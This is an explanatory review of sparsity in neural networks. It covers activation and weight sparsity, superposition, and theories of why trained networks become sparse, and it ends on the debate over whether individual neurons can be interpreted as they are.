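# Imposed and emergent structure in neural networks: when constraints help and when they block what training would find

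## What does it mean to impose structure on a network, and how could that block discovery?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training is an automatic procedure that usually starts these numbers at random values and adjusts them until the network's outputs match a body of examples well enough. The trained network tends to have an internal organisation that nobody designed, in which particular parts respond to particular things and most parts are inactive most of the time. Organisation is called emergent structure when it appears even though no term in the training objective encourages it.

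Researchers also impose structure by hand. They cap how many parts of a network can be active at once, delete connections, or retrain a finished network on a narrower goal, usually so that it needs less compute or is easier to understand. These constraints may keep training from finding a better organisation on its own.

### Weights, activations and loss

The adjustable numbers are the weights, and each belongs to a connection between two units. A unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function's output is the neuron's activation. The network learns its weights during training, and they normally stay fixed afterward, while it computes new activations for every input.

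Training also needs a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, averaged over the training examples. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard loop, which runs examples forward through the network, computes the loss, and then works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave little probability to the word or word fragment that came next.

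Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two kinds of block. Attention blocks carry information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means one unit in the middle layer of an MLP block, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way.

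### Two kinds of sparsity

A dense network uses nearly all of its neurons and connections, while a sparse network can have few active neurons, few nonzero weights, or both. Suppose a layer has 10 neurons that each read from the same 10 inputs, which makes 100 connections. If only 2 neurons fire on a given input, the layer has activation sparsity, and a different pair may fire on the next input. If only 5 of the 100 connections have nonzero weights, the layer has weight sparsity, and the same 5 connections serve every input. Either can occur without the other, since 2 neurons can fire while all 100 weights are nonzero, and all 10 neurons can fire with just 10 nonzero weights, one per neuron.

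Many recent language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their activations are rarely exactly zero. Activation sparsity is therefore also used more loosely to mean that only a small share of neurons matters for a given input. Researchers test this by ablation, switching off parts of the network and measuring how much worse it performs. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the expert layers of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Sparsity is called natural if it appears under ordinary training, and enforced if a penalty or limit was added to produce it.

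The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sorts neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each word fragment. Engineers often call such models sparse, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes them as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. In the paper's sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and a milder constraint keeps 1 activation in 4.

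Enforcing sparsity requires a way to measure it. L0 is the number of nonzero values, and L1 is the sum of their absolute sizes. Two neurons with activations of 3 and 0.5 have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. Shrinking the smaller activation to 0.25 lowers L1 to 3.25 but leaves L0 at 2, which is why gradient descent can work with an L1 penalty, while L0 provides no useful gradient. However, an L1 penalty also shrinks the strong activation, which is unwanted. A top-k rule avoids this by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero, but someone has to choose k.

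### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Much of the work on sparsity has aimed to save memory and computation. A newer motive is to make networks easier to understand, and it comes from the observation that some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. These neurons are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to one recognisable concept are called monosemantic. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, from the essay *Zoom In* (2020), is one in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A network can't be explained neuron by neuron if many of its neurons are polysemantic.

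Superposition, the best-known explanation, is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since one active concept makes others appear faintly active. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the scheme still works if each concept is present in few inputs, so that collisions are rare, and the network can tolerate some noise.

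In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers dispute how far this applies to large models, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation even for Inception v1.

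A sparsity constraint can remove superposition without achieving its designers' aim of making neurons readable. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by adding an L1 penalty on the activations, though the loss went up. Bricken and colleagues ruled it out by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but still found polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they considered a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word correctly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower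 loss.

### When a constraint acts

Constraints can enter at four points in a network's life, and the timing affects what they could possibly block.

Some constraints are built into the architecture before training starts. A convolutional layer, widely used in image recognition, connects each neuron only to a small patch of the image and reuses the same weights at every position. Hoefler and colleagues treat this as designed sparsity, because the layer amounts to a fully connected one with most of its connections fixed at zero. The choice of activation function is another such constraint. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how one activation function, the softmax linear unit, increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made other neurons harder to interpret.

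Other constraints act through the objective, as a penalty added to the loss, such as the L1 term in the toy networks. A hard limit applied during training has much the same role, though it is not strictly part of the loss. After each ordinary optimiser update, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and zero the rest. They start with a dense network and tighten the limit gradually.

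Researchers usually prune a dense network after training it, removing the weights or neurons that seem to matter least and then normally retraining what is left. Because the original training is already over, pruning at this stage can't stop it from finding something and can only destroy what it found. As Hoefler and colleagues point out, pruning after training also has the practical advantage that the original dense model is still there to compare with.

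Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of data or goals. It constrains the network through the new objective, even if it sets no weights to zero. That objective doesn't reward everything the old one did, so structure that served the old objective may decay or get overwritten.

### Constraining the model or its description

All of those interventions change the network. A researcher can instead leave the network unchanged and require the description of it to be sparse. Elhage and colleagues drew this distinction when they listed three ways to address superposition: build models without it, find a larger set of directions that describes models with it, or combine the two.

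A sparse autoencoder describes a network rather than constraining it. It is a second model trained to reconstruct the network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. They applied the L1 penalty to the coefficients of the dictionary entries and left the transformer's weights unchanged.

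A constraint applied only to the analysis of a trained network can lead researchers to misdescribe the network, but it cannot change what the network learned. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits (the sets of neurons and connections that carry out one behaviour) found through a learned dictionary may partly reflect the abstractions chosen for the analysis. They use weight sparsity to constrain both models and explanations. They train weight-sparse transformers from scratch, which constrains the model itself. They also train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translators between the two sets of activations, so that the sparse model can serve as an explanation of the dense one.

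### Over-specification and crowding out

Not every constraint is a mistake, but over-specification is suspect. It means fixing by hand a property of the solution that the task does not require and that training might have chosen differently. For example, a designer might make exactly 2 of 10 neurons fire on every input, even though nothing in the task requires that number. Easy inputs might need one neuron and hard ones four.

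The crowding-out claim is that, without the constraint, training would have found something better or something different. These are separate claims, because a constrained network could match the unconstrained one on every benchmark and still have missed an organisation that would have been easier to build on later. The general suspicion is old, and its best-known statement is Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarises as arguing that general methods that scale with computation have consistently beaten hand-encoded structure.

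A constraint can block discovery by ruling out the better solution, or by leaving it possible but keeping training from reaching it. Hoefler and colleagues review evidence that gradient descent has an easier time with networks that have more weights than they need, so a small sparse network may be able to represent a solution that training it directly would not find. In an extreme case they report, a method that pruned before training removed every weight in one layer, which cut the network in two and made it untrainable. Several studies in the same survey found that training determines early which connections matter and seldom brings back discarded ones late in the process, so a constraint in force during that early period could have effects that last after it is removed.

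However, no training is free of constraints. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many solutions, so a learner needs inductive biases (built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) to select one, as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out. The selection can be delicate. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that monosemantic structure appeared only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity, and that neither sparsity nor low training loss guaranteed it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) locates the default biases in the architecture, the optimiser, the starting weights and the stopping rule, and argues that hand-designed assumptions differ mainly in being declared openly. This seems right, and it weakens the strongest version of the claim that imposed structure crowds out what training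 would find. The realistic comparison is between the usual constraints and the same constraints plus one more, and the usual set is not guaranteed to be better.

### Three tests

The obvious way to test whether a constraint helps is to compare the performance of constrained and unconstrained networks with the same loss, size or amount of compute. The choice of which to hold equal can decide the result. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with similar pretraining loss and found that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse ones. That comparison favours the sparse models, but Gao and colleagues also call them extremely inefficient to train and run, so a comparison at equal compute would favour the dense models on capability. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that superposition helps a great deal if the number of neurons is fixed, but that arithmetic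 operations are the scarcer resource, and it is much less clear that superposition makes the best use of those.

Networks that perform equally well can differ in their internal structure, so that structure needs to be tested separately. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They worked with small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so each network draws one picture, and each neuron's behaviour can also be viewed as an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The researchers then trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two outputs matched, but the bred network had neurons for coherent parts of the picture, whereas the trained one was a patchwork,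 and changing its weights distorted the image in ways that made little sense. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies how the internal difference in such pairs affects later learning.

These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that breeding is a better way to train. The messy network came from ordinary training with no sparsity requirement, so missing what training would have found may be no loss. But the researchers suspect that training toward a single fixed target is part of what caused the mess, and a fixed target is also a constraint.

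The remaining test is to remove the constraint and see whether the lost structure returns. Hoefler and colleagues describe a training scheme that includes this step. It trains a dense network, prunes the smallest weights and retrains, then restores the missing connections and trains densely again. Networks trained this way did significantly better on unseen examples, so a temporary constraint need not do lasting harm. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the old organisation came back or a new one replaced it. If the old structure clearly failed to return, the constrained phase may have locked the network into a different solution, or the old structure may never have been much use. Distinguishing these explanations requires a control network that gets the same amount of extra training but never had the constraint.

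## How sparse do networks become without being told to, and why?

Language models become somewhat sparse without being trained to. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) reported that common input words tended to produce activity concentrated in relatively few units. Later work usually starts from the figures in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022), which counted the active neurons in trained transformers.

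### Few neurons fire on any one input

Their main example was T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, which they trained to fill in missing stretches of web text. Its neurons use ReLU, so each outputs either a positive number, which counts as active, or exactly zero. Before training, about half were active, because random weights make positive and negative sums equally likely. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 of the 3,072. The share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, ended at 6.3%.

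Average activity is low because different inputs activate different neurons, not because a few neurons always fire while the rest are dead. Li and colleagues checked this on 409,600 word fragments and found no dead neurons in the first layer. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than a tenth of the fragments, a few fired on about half, and the least active fired on about four fragments.

Larger models were sparser by this count. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, and no layer of the shallower versions got that low. Widening the layers also lowered the share of active neurons, but the number active per input still rose. Sparsity also varied by architecture. ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers, kept more than 10% of neurons active in every layer. In one of the two kinds of MLP block in MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention,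 more than half of the neurons were active.

Li and colleagues tested three explanations for this sparsity on the image transformer. The first was that meaningful labels organise the data into a compact form, but when they replaced the labels with random ones, no layer had more than 10% of its neurons active. The second was that natural images are simpler than their pixel count suggests, but every layer also stayed below 10% when they trained on random pixels. The third was that the network has more capacity than it needs to fit a finite dataset. To test this, they generated new random images and labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same example twice. The middle layers became denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

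The network becomes sparse even when trained on random pixels with random labels, which contain no structure to discover. A low count of active neurons therefore doesn't show that training has found a good organisation. Showing that those neurons correspond to anything recognisable takes separate evidence.

### Exact zeros and near zeros

The exact zeros come from ReLU, which sets every negative pre-activation (the sum that goes into the activation function) to zero. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU output small negative numbers instead. GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 and −3 into about −0.004.

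Networks trained with GELU and ReLU differ less than their outputs suggest. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained three image classifiers with GELU. Training pushed between 58% and 71% of the pre-activations below zero, but at most 8% of the outputs were effectively zero. The team then replaced GELU with ReLU, which turns every negative pre-activation into an exact zero, and fine-tuned each network for one pass through the data. The share of zeros rose to between 58% and 74%, while accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point.

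Most current language models use gated linear units, which make sparsity harder to measure. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth function, and multiplies the two results. SwiGLU is the version that uses SiLU as the smooth function. The product is close to zero whenever either factor is, but it is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive.

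*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. Its top-p rule keeps the largest activations in a layer until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if five activations have absolute values of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 16, a p of 0.75 keeps the 8 and the 4, and the sparsity is 60%. The researchers apply the same p in every layer, lower it step by step, and record the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy, which they call the critical sparsity.

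Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity without any retraining on Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and on Llama and Qwen models, using nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. It tended to rise with model size in all three families. The gated products tolerated the most zeroing. The gates themselves, which many acceleration methods rely on, tolerated no more than the raw inputs to the block, though Szatkowski and colleagues think this may change above roughly 30 billion parameters. Critical sparsity also varied a good deal between tasks, so a single percentage can't describe how much sparsity a model tolerates.

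This measures tolerance, meaning how much activity a model can lose before its average accuracy on these tasks falls by 1%. A larger model might tolerate more because it has more redundancy. Szatkowski and colleagues found some support for this, since the activations of larger models occupied a smaller fraction of the available dimensions. Tigges and colleagues defined the acceptable damage in their Qwen test as a rise in loss instead of a drop in accuracy, so the two results can't be compared directly. Sparsity figures that Shvetsov and colleagues collect from other groups range from 50% to 90% for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, though some of those groups retrained their models to reach these levels.

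### The first push downward

If labels, data and spare capacity don't explain the sparsity, the training procedure is a likely cause. Li and colleagues give a short argument about the first step of gradient descent.

In the last hidden layer of an untrained network, neuron i has activation aᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ. The network's output is the sum of every neuron's activation times its outgoing weights. With a squared-error loss, the effect on the loss of slightly raising aᵢ has three parts: aᵢ times the squared length of vᵢ, a term that depends on how vᵢ lines up with the other neurons' outgoing weights, and a term that depends on how vᵢ lines up with the correct answer. The second and third parts average to zero because the starting weights are random, independent and centred on zero. The first is positive for any active neuron, so making an active neuron less active lowers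 the loss on average.

Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds random noise to the output, and less noise is better. The calculation doesn't depend on the correct answer, which explains why random labels make so little difference. A similar result holds for cross-entropy. Inputs that activate a ReLU neuron tend to push its activation down, while inputs that leave it off send no gradient through it to push it back up.

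The proof covers only the last hidden layer and the first update, because after one step the outgoing weights are no longer independent of the answers. The evidence about later training is empirical. In BERT, another language model, Li and colleagues found that the average pre-activation started at zero and quickly became negative. In T5, the share of active neurons fell early and then stayed roughly level.

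### Weight drift

Shvetsov and colleagues extend the argument to every hidden layer of a ReLU network and add a mechanism that could make the effect last. The gradient for a single weight is the gradient at the receiving neuron's pre-activation multiplied by the activation arriving through that connection. The first factor is positive on average for active neurons, as before, and the second can't be negative if it comes from a ReLU, so gradient descent lowers the weight. Lower weights reduce the receiving neuron's pre-activation, so the neuron is off more often.

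The original argument extends to earlier layers because, for a fixed input, each later ReLU keeps some neurons and sets the others to zero. The later layers therefore multiply out to a single matrix, which can replace the outgoing weights in that argument. The matrix's columns aren't independent, but the proof requires only that they don't point in opposing directions on average.

If this mechanism is correct, the first layer's weights should not drift, because that layer receives the data directly and the data are usually centred on zero. In a five-layer MLP trained on random numbers, the first layer's weights did not drift, while those in later layers drifted negative. The drift was strongest with ReLU and weaker with GELU and SiLU, whose outputs are only mostly positive. After training on real data, 71% of pre-activations were negative in the ReLU version of an MLP, 80% in MaxViT, an image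 transformer, and 89% in GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters.

Drift explains transformers less well. A transformer's MLP block has two weight matrices, and only the second takes its input from an activation function. Shvetsov and colleagues expect drift in that second matrix, but the negative pre-activations come from the first. With GELU or SiLU, MaxViT's weights even drifted slightly positive, yet about 70% of its pre-activations were negative. Drift seems to be a good explanation for plain ReLU networks but at most a partial one for transformers.

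### Flat minima

Another explanation is that training tends to end in flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Gradient descent on small random batches is noisy, and many researchers think this noise tends to move a network out of sharp minima and into flat ones. Switched-off neurons fit this explanation because small changes to their incoming weights don't affect the output.

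Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turn this into an equation for ReLU networks. For one input, the gradient of a weight leading into an inactive neuron is zero, while for an active neuron it is the incoming value times the loss's sensitivity to that neuron's activation. The squared gradients in a layer therefore add up to the number of active neurons times their average contribution. Peng and colleagues prove that with cross-entropy this total, averaged over the training set, equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves, which they call augmented flatness (lower values mean flatter). For transformers, they have to compute it as if every position in the text had its own copy of the MLP weights. The average number of active neurons therefore equals augmented flatness divided by the average contribution of an active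 neuron.

Unlike the earlier proofs, the equation holds in networks of any depth and at any point in training. But it is an identity that would also hold for a network that stayed dense, so any explanation of sparsity has to come from how the two quantities change. In image transformers, Peng and colleagues found that both rose during training and that the denominator rose faster. For example, if curvature doubles while each active neuron's contribution grows tenfold, the active count falls to a fifth. So by this measure the networks became sparser while becoming less flat, which fits poorly with the idea that a search for flatness drives the sparsity. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for these changes.

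The most informative experiment by Peng and colleagues tests whether training favours small activations or flat stretches of the activation function. ReLU can't distinguish the two because its slope is zero wherever its output is zero. They therefore trained an image transformer using functions with a flat stretch at a nonzero output, and added extra trainable biases to strengthen the effect. In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of the neurons settled on the flat stretch, and moving it up, down, left or right didn't change this. If training generally favoured small activations, the pre-activations should have gathered where the output is zero.

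The result is consistent with the proofs about ReLU, but it counts against reading them as evidence of a general preference for low activity. It also suggests that, in networks with other activation functions, counting zeros may miss neurons that are just as unresponsive to small changes but produce a large output.

### Noise

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found a similar bias toward flat stretches when they deliberately added noise. They trained a one-layer ReLU network to reconstruct an image, or a compressed description of one, from a noisy copy. The loss had no term for activity, but they show that the noise changes the loss as if three terms rewarding certain properties had been added.

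One term rewards sparsity, because neurons well below zero block the noise that active neurons pass to the output. Another rewards distance from the threshold. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to a neuron at exactly zero, ReLU cuts off the negative half and the average output rises by about 0.40. For a neuron at −2, the rise is only about 0.008. Training therefore favours neurons that stay far below zero by default and rise far above it when needed. The remaining term rewards specialised weights, because two active neurons that respond to the same part of the input also pass on the same noise, and their errors add up.

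In a network with 10,000 neurons, more noise led to fewer active neurons, though none were dead when the sparse solution first formed. The neurons' biases (constants added to their sums) all settled near one negative value. Noise also made small three-block GPT-2 models sparser. Fairly strong noise in front of each MLP block reduced the share of active neurons from 17%, 18% and 30% in the three blocks to 6%, 2% and 13%, without significantly reducing performance. The sparsity remained after the researchers removed the noise.

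Noisy training worked less well for AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier. After the researchers removed the noise, its training accuracy recovered fully, but its accuracy on unseen images was still about 20 percentage points lower. Much of its apparent sparsity came from dead neurons.

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from their noise-free baselines that networks do not typically become sparse on their own. Their results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than this wording suggests. In the GPT-2 models of Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, the share of active neurons fell well below the 50% expected at a random start. These models were also tiny, and Li and colleagues found that sparsity grows with size. But one noise-free image classifier had 66% of its neurons active, so the push toward fewer active neurons at the start of training does not guarantee a sparse result.

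The noise explanation applies to ordinary training only if that training already has a source of noise. Peng and colleagues propose the randomness of gradient descent, which would make the noise and flat-minima accounts versions of the same idea, since both predict that neurons end up where small disturbances do the least damage. The gradient and drift accounts predict that activity falls at the start of training, whatever the data. All four accounts can be true of a ReLU network. Gradients and drift could make neurons inactive early on, and noise could later help keep them inactive, but nobody has tested this. None of the four accounts predicts how sparse a given network will be.

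### Whether natural sparsity costs anything

Shvetsov and colleagues also tested whether this inactivity hurts performance. They varied the share of zeros in four kinds of network, either with a top-k rule or by shifting the pre-activations so that a chosen percentage fell below zero. Across 79 combinations of model and sparsity, performance was nearly flat up to about 70% zeros and then fell sharply. On their fitted curve, a model loses 0.2% of its best performance at 70% zeros, about 1.5% at 80% and 11% at 90%.

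The networks behind that average responded very differently to more zeros. The plain MLP's accuracy fell from 52% with 11% zeros to 41% with 75%, and then to chance. GPT-nano's loss rose only from 3.279 with 11% zeros to 3.286 with 91%. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, explain some of this resilience, since adding one to the MLP let it keep 33% accuracy at 90% zeros. Shvetsov and colleagues say they can't explain the rest.

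A network that tolerates imposed zeros could still be harmed by the ones that arise naturally. Shifting the pre-activations back up tests this more directly, because it makes the network denser than it would have been. The networks tested this way gained little or got worse. The ReLU version of the MLP scored 46.6% at its natural level, with 71% of pre-activations negative, and between 45% and 48.3% when the researchers forced it to be denser. MaxViT got slightly worse. A ResNet scored 94.3% with 45% zeros but only 90.4% with about 12%.

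GELU beat ReLU in all four kinds of network, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points in the classifiers and by 0.03 in GPT-nano's loss, although about as many of its pre-activations were negative. Setting those values exactly to zero may hurt performance slightly, or ReLU may be harder to train because a neuron gets no gradient when its output is zero. There is no sign here that natural sparsity hurts these networks much, but the only language model tested was a small one.

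### Design choices behind unrequested sparsity

Several ordinary engineering decisions change how sparse a network becomes, so calling this sparsity natural can be misleading. The activation function probably matters most. When Li and colleagues gave BERT the tanh function, which is symmetric around zero, it did not become sparse at all, and its accuracy was significantly worse. Tanh produced no sparsity in the noise experiments either.

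Normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a workable range, also matters, but the evidence on how is mixed. Some methods also centre the numbers by subtracting their average, and where a network does this may matter more than whether it does. Shvetsov and colleagues argue that centring suppresses the drift, and point to a ResNet with a centring step directly before its ReLUs, where only 44% of pre-activations were negative. Yet in their MLP, a centring step placed before the weights instead of after them left 69% negative, compared with 71% without it. Li and colleagues removed the centring step from a ResNet and saw little change in most layers.

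Normalisation and the activation function also interact. An MLP with squared ReLU and no normalisation had 8% of its pre-activations negative and did no better than chance. With RMSNorm, which rescales activations without centring them, 65% were negative and the network learned normally. Most recent language models use RMSNorm.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects sparsity. Li and colleagues found that some ResNet layers were sparser with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, than with plain stochastic gradient descent. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that plain gradient descent with small steps and large batches could leave about half of the neurons active on one easy dataset, despite the noise.

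Peng and colleagues used such choices to make an image transformer sparser without any penalty on activity. They changed the activation function, added biases before each MLP block, and stopped the normalisation layers from shrinking their outputs. The share of active neurons fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.8%. For their language baseline, they trained an unmodified T5-Base with ReLU for 100,000 steps on part of the same web text that Li and colleagues used. Surprisingly, it ended with 29.9% of its neurons active, about eleven times the 2.7% in the earlier study. The two recipes evidently differ in some way that strongly affects sparsity. An experiment that compares natural with enforced sparsity therefore has to use the same recipe for both, or it may attribute to the constraint a difference caused by the recipe.

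## Can the neurons that training produces be understood as they are?

If only a few neurons matter for any one input, an obvious way to study a network is to work out what each of those neurons does. For several years most interpretability researchers considered this hopeless, because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence and that most neurons in today's language models make sense as they are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the first reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some people at OpenAI thought Cammarata's essay might mark a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers tended to call it fine.

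The dispute conflates three claims. The first is that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter for a given prediction. The second is that they are describable, meaning that a short text can capture what each one does. The third and most ambitious is that these descriptions together explain the whole model. Sparse neurons needn't be describable, since a neuron that rarely fires may still fire on inputs that have little in common. And accurate descriptions of every neuron might not explain why a model gave a particular answer, much as a list of every employee's duties doesn't explain a company's decision.

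### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The pessimism came from measurements. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The same year, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

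*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why the field moved on from neurons. Networks seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, so findings about one layer's neurons wouldn't carry over to the next. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also seemed to involve very many neurons at once.

Researchers therefore turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders and other methods. Bricken and colleagues rated such features on the same rubric as the neurons, and the features scored far higher. But according to Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), nobody had yet measured whether different concepts produce more distinct activation patterns in an autoencoder's features than in the original model's neurons.

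### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that made the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 famous. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car both contain. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The flames and pool tables are the strongest evidence for the V-shape explanation, because a detector of cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them.

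According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. Anyone following the network's reasoning still needs to look at other neurons to tell a cat from a car.

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons that later neurons could read. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that the network has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, so an overlap between cars and dogs may not be a way of storing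 the car. If he is right, a founding example of superposition in a real network is mistaken. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are unaffected, because their superposition is visible in the weights.

### Growth or packing

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to detect things closely related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

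Recursive generalisation differs from superposition in what should happen when a network runs short of neurons. Under superposition, the network should start combining unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time. Under recursive generalisation, it should still group similar things, but more coarsely. Cammarata trained improved versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports coarser grouping in smaller networks. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

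His most striking result was in the last layer of that network, where almost none of the neurons were originally easy to interpret. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. After that, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Because the retrained network has no more neurons than the original, a shortage of neurons can't by itself explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret.

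The experiment also complicates the idea that constraints crowd out what training would naturally find. Neither version's objective rewarded readable neurons, so the messy neurons and the orderly ones were both emergent. The designers' choice of architecture determined which emerged, and here the more deliberately engineered version gave the tidier result. However, this comparison relies on Cammarata's judgment of how easy the neurons were to interpret, which a program can't simply count.

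Theory gives him partial support. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that the world consists of distinct hidden causes, that only a few are present at a time, and that activations can't be negative. Under these assumptions, it proves that individual neurons in the statistically best code line up with individual causes. But it also proves that when there are too few neurons for the causes, the best code spreads each cause over several neurons in a way that still lets a decoder recover it, which is much closer to superposition than to coarser grouping.

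The two pictures may differ because they assume different things about concepts. If the causes have nothing in common, a network with too few neurons has no sensible way to merge them. Real concepts come in families, so a network can save neurons by treating all cars alike, for example. Which picture better fits a large language model probably depends on how much of what it learns comes in such families, and we can't determine that from the theorem or the image classifiers.

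A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. For example, one concept might set two neurons both to 1, while another sets them to 1 and −1. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but nothing is in superposition, because there are as many neurons as concepts and the two patterns are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. A network of mostly readable neurons could also have superposition if it stored further concepts in faint combinations of those neurons. Evidence about individual neurons therefore can't fully settle the question about superposition.

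### How few neurons a prediction needs

The main evidence that neurons are sparse in the newer sense comes from Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's co-workers at Goodfire. In their ablation test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

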